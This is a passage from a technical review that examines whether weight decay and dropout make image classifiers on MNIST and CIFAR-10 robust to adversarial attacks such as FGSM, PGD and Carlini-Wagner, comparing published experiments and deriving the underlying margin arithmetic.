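Training error was lowest at small λ and adversarial distance was highest at large λ, so the two goals conflict. Test error was lowest in between. Raising λ from a small value can therefore improve both test accuracy and robustness until test error reaches its minimum. Beyond that point, raising λ further increases robustness but reduces test accuracy, sometimes severely. At λ = 10 million, the SVM for 1 versus 8 had very high training and test errors. The adversarial distance does not depend on b, so when the penalty is extreme, training no longer places the boundary properly between the classes.

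These experiments measure average L2 distance, but FGSM's effect on a linear score depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so a larger d_adv may not improve accuracy under FGSM by the same amount. The average can also be large while a minority of images still lie close to the boundary.

### LeNet with a thousand times the decay

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so no single angle describes it. But most of the networks in these experiments use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Around any given image, such a network behaves like a linear classifier, and Tanay and Griffin's equation becomes

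s(x) = ‖∇ₓs‖ d(x)

where ∇ₓs is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and d(x) is now an estimate of the distance to the boundary. The size of the gradient takes the place of ‖w‖. Weight decay shrinks it indirectly, by shrinking the weights in every layer.

The effect compounds with depth. Galloway and colleagues note that in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights of all l layers by a factor a multiplies the logits by aˡ. With four layers, weights that are 10% smaller give logits that are 34% smaller. Smaller logits make the softmax probabilities less extreme, so images the network already classifies correctly still contribute to the loss.

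Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet on MNIST, one with a weight decay of 0.0001 and one with 0.1. Both copies otherwise used the same training settings: 50 epochs (passes through the training images), batches of 300, a learning rate of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. Each run had about 10,000 weight updates. If the decay acts through the momentum term, as an L2 penalty would, a weight that received no other updates would shrink by about 0.5% over training at the low setting and by more than 99% at the high one. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a strong penalty with none.

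Tanay and Griffin then attacked one randomly chosen image of each digit, pushing the 0 towards the label 1, the 1 towards 2, and so on. The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the network gave the wrong label a probability of 95%. A network with smaller logits is less confident about everything, so it would have been harder to push to 95% even if its boundary was no farther away. To correct for this, they rescaled each network's logits so that its median confidence on the test images was 95%.

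The attack needed perturbations with larger L2 norms to fool the strongly decayed network, and those perturbations were easier for people to interpret. The strongly decayed network had a final test error of 1.2%, against 1.6% for the other copy, so it gained robustness without losing clean accuracy. Tanay and Griffin contrasted this result with the failed L1 test of 2014. They concluded that strong weight decay reduces the problem in simple settings but is not a complete solution.

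The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from ten images and one training run per setting, and the attack was not FGSM. Two later papers add some support. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves something close to the tilting argument for two-layer networks. If the training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, standard training leaves large gradients in directions perpendicular to that subspace, and small L2 perturbations in those directions can change the network's classification. A sufficiently large L2 penalty makes the network significantly more robust to these perturbations, as does starting from smaller weights.

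The second is experimental. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) examines how densely a network's linear regions are packed around the data. This density falls late in training while robustness to adversarial examples improves. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, trained on a subset of MNIST, the fall appeared to come earlier with stronger weight decay. This links weight decay to robustness only through the density of linear regions, and the link is a correlation.

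### Threes and sevens under FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.25. FGSM is a severe test of this model because its score is linear in the input. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor revisited the task with the strong penalties that the 2014 experiment had left out.

| Logistic regression, 3 versus 7 | Error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 |
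|---|---|
| Baseline from 2014 | 99% |
| L2 penalty, weights started from the class means | 59% |
| L2 penalty from scratch, λ = 3.25 | 64% |
| L1 penalty from scratch, λ = 3.25 | 43% |
| L1 penalty from scratch, λ = 32 | 25% |
| FGSM adversarial training at ε = 0.25 | about 29% |

The model in the second row began training with weights built from the average 3 and the average 7, which already gives it an untilted boundary. Its clean error was 4%, two and a half times the baseline's. A strong L2 penalty can evidently produce most of this model's robustness without those starting weights, rather than only preserve what they provide. The model in the third row started without them and reached 64%, only five points worse, though with λ = 3.25, compared with 0.05 for the second-row model.

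A more serious problem is that the errors remain high. The task has only two answers, so a classifier that always answered "7" would be wrong about half the time, and no attack could make it worse. At ε = 0.25, both L2 models do much better than the baseline but still worse than this constant classifier. Only the L1 models and the adversarially trained one beat it. The L2 penalty's benefit would have to come mainly at smaller perturbations.

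The L1 results are stronger evidence that a weight penalty can protect against FGSM. With λ = 32, the penalized model had a slightly lower error under attack than the model trained on FGSM images, which had a clean error of about 4%. L1 suits an attack that limits the change to each pixel, so we would expect it to do better than L2 at the same λ, as it did. A λ of 32 is also 12,800 times the coefficient that Goodfellow and colleagues had found too large for the first layer of a maxout network. The two models are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is large enough that the 2014 test is weak evidence about strong penalties in general.

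Galloway and colleagues also refined the theory. Tanay and Griffin had described strong weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training, because both make the loss count images that the classifier already gets right. For an attack of L2 size ε on a linear classifier, adversarial training replaces the quantity inside the loss with

‖w‖ (y·d(x) − ε)

Adversarial training therefore subtracts a fixed amount from every distance, while weight decay multiplies every distance by a smaller number. If ε is larger than most of the distances, adversarial training moves nearly every training image to the wrong side of the decision boundary. Galloway and colleagues found that adversarial training of this kind became unstable at ε = 0.5 and failed. Stronger weight decay makes a classifier underfit, but it doesn't move the images across the boundary. From this they argued that weight decay is the sounder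 method.

### Why the authors preferred L2

Galloway and colleagues preferred L2 to L1, although L1 gave lower error on FGSM examples. They wanted a classifier to withstand attacks that its designer had not planned for, and they thought L1 had merely tailored the classifier to FGSM.

A model with a strong L1 penalty bases its decision on only a few pixels. FGSM training had the same effect on logistic regression and produced similar-looking weights. FGSM can change each of those pixels only by ε, but an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount can easily fool a classifier that relies on so few.

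To test this, Galloway and colleagues set a small number of pixels to 1, at the positions where the sparse models had their largest positive and negative weights. This reduced the accuracy of models specialized for FGSM to chance or worse. For the model trained on FGSM images at ε = 0.25, changing about 20 of the 784 pixels was enough to wipe out its accuracy. The undefended model was robust to this attack, although FGSM defeats it easily. The L2 models were reasonably robust to both attacks, and their accuracy fell gradually as the perturbations grew.

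This supports a preference for L2, but the test was not neutral, because the pixel positions came from the weights of the FGSM-trained and L1 models. If Galloway and colleagues used the same positions against every model, as their description suggests, the attack targeted the sparse models' weak points and only transferred to the L2 model. An attacker who chose the L2 model's own most influential pixels would presumably do better. Fooling the L2 model should still take more changes, since it spreads its weight over more pixels, but the experiment does not show how many more.

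### A small network on CIFAR-10

Galloway and colleagues next trained a four-layer convolutional network on colour photographs. It had about 185,000 weights and no batch normalization. One version had an L2 penalty of λ = 0.001 and the other had none, and both trained for 250 epochs with Adam. They compared the network with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a 32-layer residual network with roughly 250 times as many parameters.

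Both versions also had adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues report training the networks on ordinary images for 50 epochs and on PGD images for the other 200, with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The comparison therefore measures what an L2 penalty adds to adversarial training, and it cannot show that the penalty alone would protect a photograph classifier.

The penalty gave a modest gain in robustness over a useful range of attack budgets. Under a 20-step PGD attack with budgets below 16/255 (0.063), the penalized network was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate, with the largest gap, 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the unpenalized network did better, but by then accuracy was only about 15%. FGSM reduced the penalized network's accuracy almost as much as the 20-step attack did, so testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness only slightly.

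The comparison with the large network supports weight decay less than Galloway and colleagues suggest. Their small network is more accurate only at budgets above 40/255, or 0.16. Its accuracy there must be about 15% or lower, since it had already fallen to that level at 16/255, and random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. At the budgets people normally use on CIFAR-10, the large network is more accurate.

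The small network did much better when pixel values were randomly swapped within each colour channel separately. With 26% of the values swapped, its accuracy was 63.1%, against 31.7% for the PGD-trained residual network and 15.4% for the same residual network with ordinary training. The penalty helped at every level of swapping, but the two networks also differ in depth and size, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the penalty. The swaps were also random, whereas an attacker who can compute gradients would choose the changes more carefully.

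Galloway and colleagues tried such an attacker, using a method that searches for pairs of values to push to the extreme. On 10 images, with at most 1% of the values changed, 20% of the attacks succeeded against the small network and 33% against the large one. On 100 images, the figures were 26.9% and 28.4%, so most of the small network's apparent advantage disappeared.

### Deeper networks and the cost in clean accuracy

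The best results come from small models, partly by design. Galloway and colleagues chose 32 filters for the first layer of their network because that was roughly the largest version they could regularize enough to stop it from memorizing training images. In Tanay and Griffin's experience, weight decay helped less as models became more nonlinear. They left open whether better tuning could fix this or the obstacle was fundamental, and suspected that a satisfying solution would need new ideas.

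Their doubt has a basis in the theory, which assumes that a network is linear around each image. The estimated distance to the boundary is reliable only while that assumption holds. In a deep network the slope can change within a short distance, so pushing the estimated boundary away does not guarantee that the real one has moved.

Whether strong weight decay lowers clean accuracy seems to depend on how well regularized the model already was. LeNet had almost no effective penalty at the low setting, and strong decay improved both its test error and its robustness. Logistic regression on 3s and 7s was already accurate, and its clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. The SVM experiments fit the same pattern, with an optimum at intermediate penalties and a trade-off between robustness and accuracy beyond it. The objection about lost accuracy is therefore fair for very strong penalties, but someone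 who has never tuned λ may gain some robustness without losing clean accuracy.

Later work on larger networks has mostly studied weight decay alongside adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing weight decay from adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 5.06 percentage points. That drop is close in size to the gain Galloway and colleagues measured on a far smaller network. The best weight decay was 0.0005, and higher values did not improve robustness further.

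*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) studies catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM abruptly loses its robustness. Adding an L2 penalty directly did not prevent this collapse in the later stages of training. The result is evidence against the broader claim that weight decay is more dependable than dropout, but it does not refute the experiments on LeNet or logistic regression, which used no adversarial training.

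## The case that dropout helps, in training or at test time

Researchers make two different claims when they say dropout protects a classifier. The first is that training with dropout produces weights that are harder to exploit, even though all the network's units are active when it classifies. The second is that using dropout at test time might protect a network because the attacker cannot know which units will be missing.

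Dropout in training and dropout at test time need different evidence to show that they help. A network that used dropout only in training is fixed when it is attacked, so an attacker who has the weights can compute its input gradient exactly. With test-time dropout, the gradient changes from one run to the next, and an attack may fail only because the attacker estimated the gradient badly. Papers sometimes cite results on one kind of dropout to support the other.

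### Low dropout rates in a very small network

Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested dropout used only in training. They trained 100 networks on MNIST at each of several dropout rates. Every network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units with dropout, and ten outputs, and was trained until it reached 96% accuracy. They then ran FGSM on all 10,000 test images at ε = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and averaged the seven accuracies into one score.

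Networks trained with dropout rates between 0.035 and 0.05 scored significantly higher than networks trained without dropout. Sardar and colleagues describe the gain as small and say it may depend on the dataset and the training settings. Networks trained with higher dropout rates scored lower than those trained without dropout.

With 100 networks per rate, chance differences between training runs matter much less than in Huang and colleagues' 2015 comparison, which reported one result per network. A bigger problem is that the hidden layer has only 20 units. At a rate of 0.05, dropout removes one of them on average, and more than a third of the training images pass through the complete network. A rate of 0.5, which is common in layers with hundreds of units, would leave about ten units to tell ten digits apart. The loss at higher rates may have occurred because the network had too few units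 left, in which case it is weak evidence about wider networks.

The stopping rule gives all the networks roughly the same clean accuracy, which makes their scores easier to compare. But dropout usually slows training, so networks with higher dropout rates probably needed more weight updates to reach 96%, and the length of training can also affect robustness. Their 4% error rate is more than twice that of the 100-unit networks in the 2013 experiments. Training and test accuracy differed by about one percentage point at most, so if dropout helped these networks, it probably didn't do so by reducing overfitting.

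Averaging over ε hides where the gain occurred. One of the seven values is clean accuracy, which the stopping rule had already fixed. A gain of seven points at ε = 0.05 alone would raise the score by one point, and so would a gain of one point at every ε. A gain at small ε could also cancel a loss at large ε, so dropout might have helped at some values of ε even at the high dropout rates that scored lower. The sigmoid outputs can also saturate, which would make FGSM a weaker test.

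Sardar and colleagues expected a network to be more robust if separate groups of units handled separate digits. They estimated how much information about each digit passes through each hidden unit, and called a network "smeared" if the same units served many digits. Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates, and the more smeared networks were less robust. They concluded that dropout is of quite limited use against adversarial examples and that looking for ways to reduce smearing would be better. However, they computed this correlation across networks trained at all the dropout rates, so it may partly reflect the lower robustness found at high rates.

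### Larger networks trained with dropout

Sardar and colleagues say their result confirms earlier findings, but the two papers they cite for this had other aims. Vivek and Babu's *Single-Step Adversarial Training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) is about dropout within adversarial training. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed test-time dropout as a defense.

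Wang and colleagues' paper does include a useful control, because they also attacked networks that had used dropout only in training. These were convolutional networks with two fully connected layers before the output, and dropout acted on the first of the two. The researchers used three attacks:

- FGSM, at ε = 0.25.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which picks out the most influential pixels and changes only those.
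- The Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower method that searches for the smallest L2 change that will produce a chosen wrong label.

All three attacks were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if the network gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Dataset and attack | No dropout | Dropout in training only | Dropout in training and at test time |
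|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 40.67 | 22.74 | 16.44 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 32.48 | 15.87 | 13.89 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 91.89 | 90.67 | 26.78 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 100 | 13.89 |

Wang and colleagues do not state the training dropout rate for the 40.67% and 91.89% figures, but both presumably come from a network without dropout.

Under FGSM, most of the improvement came from dropout in training, which accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction on MNIST and nearly nine tenths on CIFAR-10. This control is better evidence for the claim Sardar and colleagues wanted to support than the paper's main result is.

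It is still weak evidence, because a targeted attack can fool the network without producing the intended class. If the attacker wants a 3 to be classified as a 5 and the network classifies it as an 8, the table counts the attack as a failure. FGSM at ε = 0.25 makes most undefended MNIST networks misclassify most images, so the error rate could be much higher than the targeted success rate of 40.67%. Dropout in training may have made it harder to cause a specific error without reducing the total number of errors.

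The Carlini-Wagner row cannot settle the question either. That attack can keep enlarging its change to the image until it works, so it should succeed nearly every time against any fixed network. A benefit from training would show up in how large a change the attack needs.

In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) measured the size of adversarial changes for networks trained with many different settings. The paper shares its title with a master's thesis by Burkard (2017), so the experiments may date from then. The reference network was a LeNet trained on MNIST without dropout. They changed one setting at a time and required at least 98% clean accuracy. For each network, they took one typical image of each digit, used the Carlini-Wagner attack to turn it into each of the other digits, and averaged the L2 size of the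 changes.

Dropping input pixels during training was among the most helpful settings. The average change needed was 2.28 for the reference network, 2.37 with an input dropout rate of 0.1, and 2.63 with a rate of 0.5, and it rose at every step in between. To see how much this figure varies by chance, Burkard and Lagesse trained 100 copies of the reference network and found a standard deviation of 0.03. The increase of 0.35 is more than eleven times that, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

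However, the increase is modest, about 15%. An FGSM perturbation on MNIST has an L2 size of at most 28ε, so if the attack found the smallest change in each case, FGSM would need an ε of at least 0.081 to turn an image into a digit 2.28 away, and at least 0.094 for a digit 2.63 away. The average also covers every target digit, whereas an attacker who only wants an error can choose the easiest one. Other design choices changed this average more than dropout did. For example, making the convolutional filters advance two pixels at a time instead of one cut it from 2.28 to 1.60.

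Dropout on the fully connected layer had only a small effect, though low rates gave a slight increase. L1 and L2 penalties had no significant effect, but Burkard and Lagesse do not give the coefficients they used, and the 98% requirement would have excluded very strong penalties. Their network combining all the best settings, including an input dropout rate of 0.4, reached 2.58, practically the same as the 2.57 with that input dropout alone. They warned against relying on these settings as a defense.

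Burkard and Lagesse suggest that input dropout might do more than dropout on hidden units because it works like extra training data, since the network has to recognize digits with up to half their pixels missing. This is plausible for MNIST, where a digit with missing pixels is often still readable. Their result is therefore evidence about dropping pixels, which few of the other experiments did.

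Ke, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Group-Wise Dynamic Dropout Based on Latent Semantic Variations*, found no such benefit from ordinary dropout on hidden units. They trained an 18-layer residual network with batch normalization and attacked it with white-box FGSM, using only images it had already classified correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, ordinary dropout lowered accuracy under attack from 36.35% to 31.43% at ε = 0.03, and from 11.95% to 5.85% at ε = 0.06. On CIFAR-100, which contains colour pictures in 100 classes, it made almost no difference.

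Ke and colleagues' own adaptive version of dropout did far better. It groups features that behave alike and sets a separate dropout rate for each group, with lower rates for larger groups. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.03 rose to 54.92%. Under ten-step PGD at the same ε, the adaptive network's accuracy was 27.05%, compared with 8.98% for the network without dropout. The researchers left the Carlini-Wagner attack to future work, so it is not clear how much of the gain would hold against another type of attack. These results support only the adaptive method, since standard dropout did worse than no dropout on the same images.

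### Dropout left on while the network classifies

In the most striking result in favour of dropout, Wang and colleagues reduced the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST from 100% to 13.89%. They first picked the training dropout rate that gave the best clean accuracy, then raised the test-time rate step by step for as long as the loss of clean accuracy stayed within a set limit. On MNIST they chose a training rate of 0.3 and a test-time rate of 0.5, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with both rates at 0.7, the attack succeeded 43.33% of the time and clean accuracy was 77%.

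Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the weights, which layer uses dropout, and both dropout rates. The attack computed each gradient on a randomly thinned network. The researchers sampled the gradient repeatedly for the same CIFAR-10 image and found that it varied more as the test-time rate increased. They attributed the defense's success to this variation, reasoning that it makes an adversarial image harder to find.

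The way the Carlini-Wagner attack works suggests another reason. For a target label t and a change δ, it minimizes

D(δ) + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ)

Here D measures the size of the change, c is a constant, Zᵢ is the logit for class i, and κ sets how far the target logit must exceed the largest other logit. With κ = 0, the attack can't reduce f any further once the two are equal. The first term then keeps the change as small as possible, so the finished image lies just across the decision boundary. A different thinned network has a slightly different boundary and can easily classify the image correctly again. This fits the results on MNIST, where a test-time dropout rate of only 0.1 cut the attack's success from 100% to 24.66%. An attacker facing a random network would sensibly choose a larger κ and accept a larger change. Wang and colleagues do not report the value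 they used.

*An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (Goel, 2020) reports a large benefit from test-time dropout under FGSM. A convolutional network on MNIST had 98% clean accuracy and 23% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1. With test-time dropout in three layers, clean accuracy was 96% and accuracy under attack was 79%. Under PGD, accuracy was 62.5% with test-time dropout and 20% without it.

Several details make the 79% hard to interpret. Goel does not say whether the attack used gradients from the network with dropout or from the baseline. If it used the baseline, the 79% is only a transfer result. Goel also chose the dropout rates (0.45, 0.03 and 0.075) partly by their accuracy on adversarial versions of the test images. The final network was trained with those rates, so the comparison changes dropout in training and at test time together.

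The other defenses in the review suggest that the attack was fairly weak. Thresholding each pixel to full brightness or zero gave 91% accuracy at ε = 0.1, better than test-time dropout, but only 5% at ε = 0.3. Adversarial training reached only 61%, but Goel trained on a fixed set of FGSM images instead of making new ones as the weights changed. Test-time dropout was more accurate than either defense at larger ε, though Goel reports only that its accuracy stayed above 40% at ε = 0.2.

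### Averaging out the randomness

An attacker who uses the gradient of just one thinned network is almost certainly aiming at the wrong one. The obvious response is to aim at all of them at once. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, worked out the FGSM version of this attack. If m stands for one random choice of active units and J_m for the loss of the resulting network, the attacker wants to raise the average loss over all choices of m. To a first approximation, the best change within the budget is

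ε · sign(E_m[∇ₓJ_m])

where E_m denotes the average over the random choices. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so the attacker estimates it by drawing many thinned networks and averaging their gradients.

Suppose the true average gradient at every pixel of an MNIST image has size 0.2, and single draws scatter normally around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then gives the correct sign at about 58% of the pixels, so an attack that uses it pushes 454 pixels the right way and 330 the wrong way, a net gain of 124. Averaging 100 draws shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the correct sign at about 98% of the pixels, for a net gain of 748. If the score is roughly linear, the attack that averages 100 draws does about six times as much damage as the single-draw attack with the same ε.

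An attack with many steps already averages partly over the random networks, since each step can use a new thinned network. That makes Wang and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner result more impressive than a defense against single-draw FGSM would be. But they do not describe averaging several gradients within a step, so the attacker's search was noisier than necessary.

Dhillon and colleagues averaged the gradients over many random draws when they tested their own defense, stochastic activation pruning (SAP). Like test-time dropout, SAP removes random units while the network classifies, but it is more likely to keep units with large outputs. They applied it to a 20-layer residual network already trained on CIFAR-10. Their main FGSM tests used 100 draws, and they found that more draws made the attack stronger. Even with 1,000 draws, SAP was more accurate than the ordinary network at ε = 1/255 and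 2/255. They estimate that attacking 512 images on eight graphics processors takes about 0.6 hours with 100 draws and about 6 hours with 1,000.

Attackers can also switch the randomness off, which takes much less computation. Dhillon and colleagues tried this with an attack that repeats small FGSM steps. They used the ordinary network, which has the same weights as the SAP network, to make adversarial images, then tested the SAP network on them. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

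| Network under attack | Source of the gradients | ε = 0 | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary network | 89.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 31.0 |
| With SAP | SAP network, 10 draws per step | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| With SAP | Ordinary network | 83.3 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 50.8 |

At ε = 4/255, the SAP network's accuracy was 76.7% under the attack that used its own gradients and 50.8% under the attack that ignored its randomness. Someone who knows the weights can run either attack, so the lower figure is the better estimate of robustness, and a stronger attack might lower it further. Using that figure reduces SAP's apparent lead over the ordinary network from 46 percentage points to 20. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the difference between the two attacks' results to noise in the random network's gradients.

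An attacker can use the same shortcut against test-time dropout by computing the gradient with all units active, which takes a single pass. Wang and colleagues do not report attacking their random network this way. Until someone does, the 13.89% is best read as the success rate of one noisy attack, and a better-designed attack could well exceed it.

Randomness can also help the attacker. An altered image that fools 20% of the thinned networks will usually fail on the first attempt, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of getting the wrong label at least once. The defender can prevent this by averaging the outputs of many thinned networks before choosing a label, as Dhillon and colleagues did in their tests. But the classifier then becomes nearly deterministic, so the attacker no longer has to guess which units will be missing.

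### Three ways of using dropout on CIFAR-10

Dhillon and colleagues also tested ordinary dropout as an alternative to SAP, on the same type of network and with attacks that averaged the gradients of random networks. They compared three arrangements:

- They added dropout at test time to a network trained without it. At low dropout rates, the network did about as well as the ordinary one against small perturbations, but its accuracy fell quickly as the perturbations grew.
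- They trained networks with dropout and left it on at test time. These performed much like the ordinary network and were no more robust.
- They trained networks with dropout and switched it off at test time, with the same result.

These controls are evidence against both claims for dropout. They are the only experiment here that separates dropout in training from dropout at test time on one architecture under FGSM with averaged gradients. Adding random noise to the weights or unit outputs did not help either, so randomness alone does not seem to be enough to protect a network.

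The controls cover only one residual network on CIFAR-10, so they do not rule out a benefit in the smaller MNIST networks that produced most of the favourable results. The networks trained with dropout also trained for 250 epochs, compared with 150 for the ordinary network, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of dropout.

Dhillon and colleagues suspected that dropout fails as a defense for the same reason that it works as a regularizer. Training with dropout pushes all the thinned networks to give similar answers, so an image that fools one of them is likely to fool the rest. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the gradients vary a great deal at high dropout rates, because networks that give similar answers on ordinary images can still have noisy gradients around them. That noise would hinder an attacker who relies on single draws of the gradient,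 as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but would matter much less to one who averages over many draws.

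## What a weight penalty or dropout controls

A regularizer can protect a classifier against FGSM only if it reduces the quantity that FGSM exploits. For a linear classifier, that quantity is the L1 norm of the weights. An L1 penalty limits this norm directly, an L2 penalty limits it only loosely, and dropout leaves part of it uncontrolled. Hidden layers complicate all three relationships.

### The damage FGSM does

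Take a linear classifier with score s(x) = w·x + b and labels y of +1 or −1, so that the margin y·s(x) is positive whenever the classifier is right. FGSM shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, always towards the wrong class, so the margin falls by

ε Σ|wⱼ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. If pixel values may go below 0 or above 1, the classifier still labels the image correctly exactly when

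y·s(x) / ‖w‖₁ > ε

This ratio is the image's L∞ distance to the decision boundary. Dividing by the L2 norm instead gives the L2 distance that Tanay and Griffin used.

A network with hidden layers has no single weight vector, but for a small change r its loss is approximately

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + r·∇ₓJ

The input gradient now plays the part of w, and the same reasoning shows that FGSM raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁.

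Smaller weights or gradients do not always make a classifier more robust. In the earlier example with 784 weights of size 0.05, FGSM at ε = 0.1 lowers a margin of 2 to −1.92. If we halve all the weights and b, the margin starts at 1 and FGSM lowers it by 1.96 to −0.96, so the classifier is still wrong. The attack now raises the logistic loss by 0.97 instead of 1.93, but halving the weights and b has not changed the decision on any image, clean or attacked.

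A weight penalty can therefore improve a linear classifier's accuracy under FGSM only if it changes the weights relative to one another. A strong L2 penalty can do this during training by keeping scores small, so that correctly classified images still contribute to the loss. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with the L2 norm of each layer's weights held fixed. Networks with larger fixed norms were less robust, which fits this account. Rescaling the weights of a trained ReLU network without biases could not have had that effect, so the norm presumably acted through training.

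### L2 penalties and L∞ attacks

Even when a penalty does change the relative weights, it may change the wrong ones. Consider two weight vectors for MNIST images, both with an L2 norm of 1. One has a single weight of 1 and 783 zeros, so its L1 norm is also 1. The other has 784 weights of 1/28, and its L1 norm is 28. An L2 penalty is the same for both, but FGSM at ε = 0.1 lowers the first classifier's margin by 0.1 and the second's by 2.8. In general, for n pixels,

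‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √n ‖w‖₂

so on MNIST, a limit on the L2 norm leaves the possible damage uncertain by a factor of 28.

The spread-out vector may be just as robust if its weight is on useful pixels, because its margin is then larger too. Suppose the averages of the two classes differ by 0.6 at each of 100 pixels, the other 684 pixels carry no information, and the boundary passes midway between the averages. A classifier with a weight of 1 on one informative pixel gives the average image of each class a margin of 0.3, and FGSM needs ε = 0.3 to remove it. A classifier with a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 informative pixels has a margin of 3 and an L1 norm of 10, so FGSM again needs ε = 0.3.

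The harm comes from weight on the useless pixels. If the second classifier also has a weight of 0.01 on each of the other 684, its margin on the average image stays at 3, but its L1 norm rises from 10 to 16.84, so FGSM can erase that margin with an ε of only 0.18. An L1 penalty would rise by 68%, but an L2 penalty would rise by only 7%, because small weights contribute very little once squared. Weight decay therefore discourages these stray weights, but much less than their effect under FGSM would justify.

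Real classifiers have stray weights of this kind. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, examined the FGSM perturbation that Goodfellow and colleagues published for their classifier of 3s and 7s. The perturbation has a noisy border about 3 to 5 pixels wide, where the digits have almost no ink and the weights are close to but not exactly zero. FGSM changes these pixels as much as any others. For a version of the classifier whose weights can take only two values, Galloway and colleagues suggested cropping the images or removing the connections to the border pixels.

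Their L2-penalized classifier hardly had the problem. They attacked it with a variant of FGSM that changes a pixel less if its weight is very close to zero. This reduced the average distortion from 4.57% to 4.00%, but the error barely changed, from 59.1% to 58.9%, so the smallest weights contributed little to the error. The penalty may not be the only reason, since training started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which is already nearly zero at the border.

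### Adversarial training compared with an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty charges for exactly the norm that FGSM exploits, so one might expect it to have the same effect as adversarial training. Logistic regression is simple enough to compare the two term by term. With ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), the loss on a clean image is

ζ(−y·s(x))

The gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels points along −y·w, so FGSM replaces x with x − εy·sign(w). The label appears twice in the new margin, once in the attack and once in the margin itself, and y² = 1. The margin therefore falls by ε‖w‖₁ for both classes, and adversarial training minimizes the average of

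ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Goodfellow and colleagues printed a slightly different formula in 2014. They gave the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), leaving out the label, and y also multiplies the L1 norm in their loss. Galloway and colleagues pointed out the omission. For images with y = −1, the printed formula makes the attack appear to help the classifier. If such an image has a margin of 2 and ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92, its loss under attack should be ζ(1.92), or 2.06, but the printed formula gives ζ(−5.92), or 0.003. Minimizing the printed loss would reward large weights on one class and penalize them on the other.

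The corrected loss can be set beside an ordinary L1 penalty:

ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁

The adversarial loss has the L1 norm of the weights inside ζ, and the penalized loss has it outside. The slope of ζ is always below 1, so moving ε‖w‖₁ outside can only increase the total. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss is therefore at most the clean loss plus ε‖w‖₁. Training with an L1 penalty with λ = ε thus minimizes an upper bound on the loss that adversarial training minimizes.

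The gap between the two losses depends on the image. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2, the attack raises the loss on a misclassified image with a margin of −3 from 3.05 to 5.01, almost the full 2. For an image with a margin of 8, it raises the loss from 0.0003 to only 0.0025. The L1 penalty adds 2 in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage of adversarial training, because its penalty fades once the classifier has comfortable margins, whereas an L1 penalty keeps shrinking the weights.

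Galloway and colleagues found that the penalty did not fade in practice at ε = 0.25. Early in training, most attacked images had poor margins, so ζ was nearly a straight line and the attack acted like an added L1 penalty. This shrank the weights, which made predictions less confident and kept the images in the nearly straight part of ζ. By the time training left that part, few nonzero weights remained. After enough steps, the classifier always reached the same sparse weights, regardless of its starting point or whether it also had weight decay. The fading would matter more at a smaller ε, where confident correct predictions are possible even under attack.

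With more than two classes, an L1 penalty overestimates the damage further. It adds up the weights of every class score as though the attacker could make the worst change to each score separately. But the attacker must use the same perturbation for every score, and the direction that most raises one wrong score usually does not raise the others as much as possible. Hidden layers allow further overestimation, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained their failed first-layer experiment.

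### Dropout as a penalty that depends on the data

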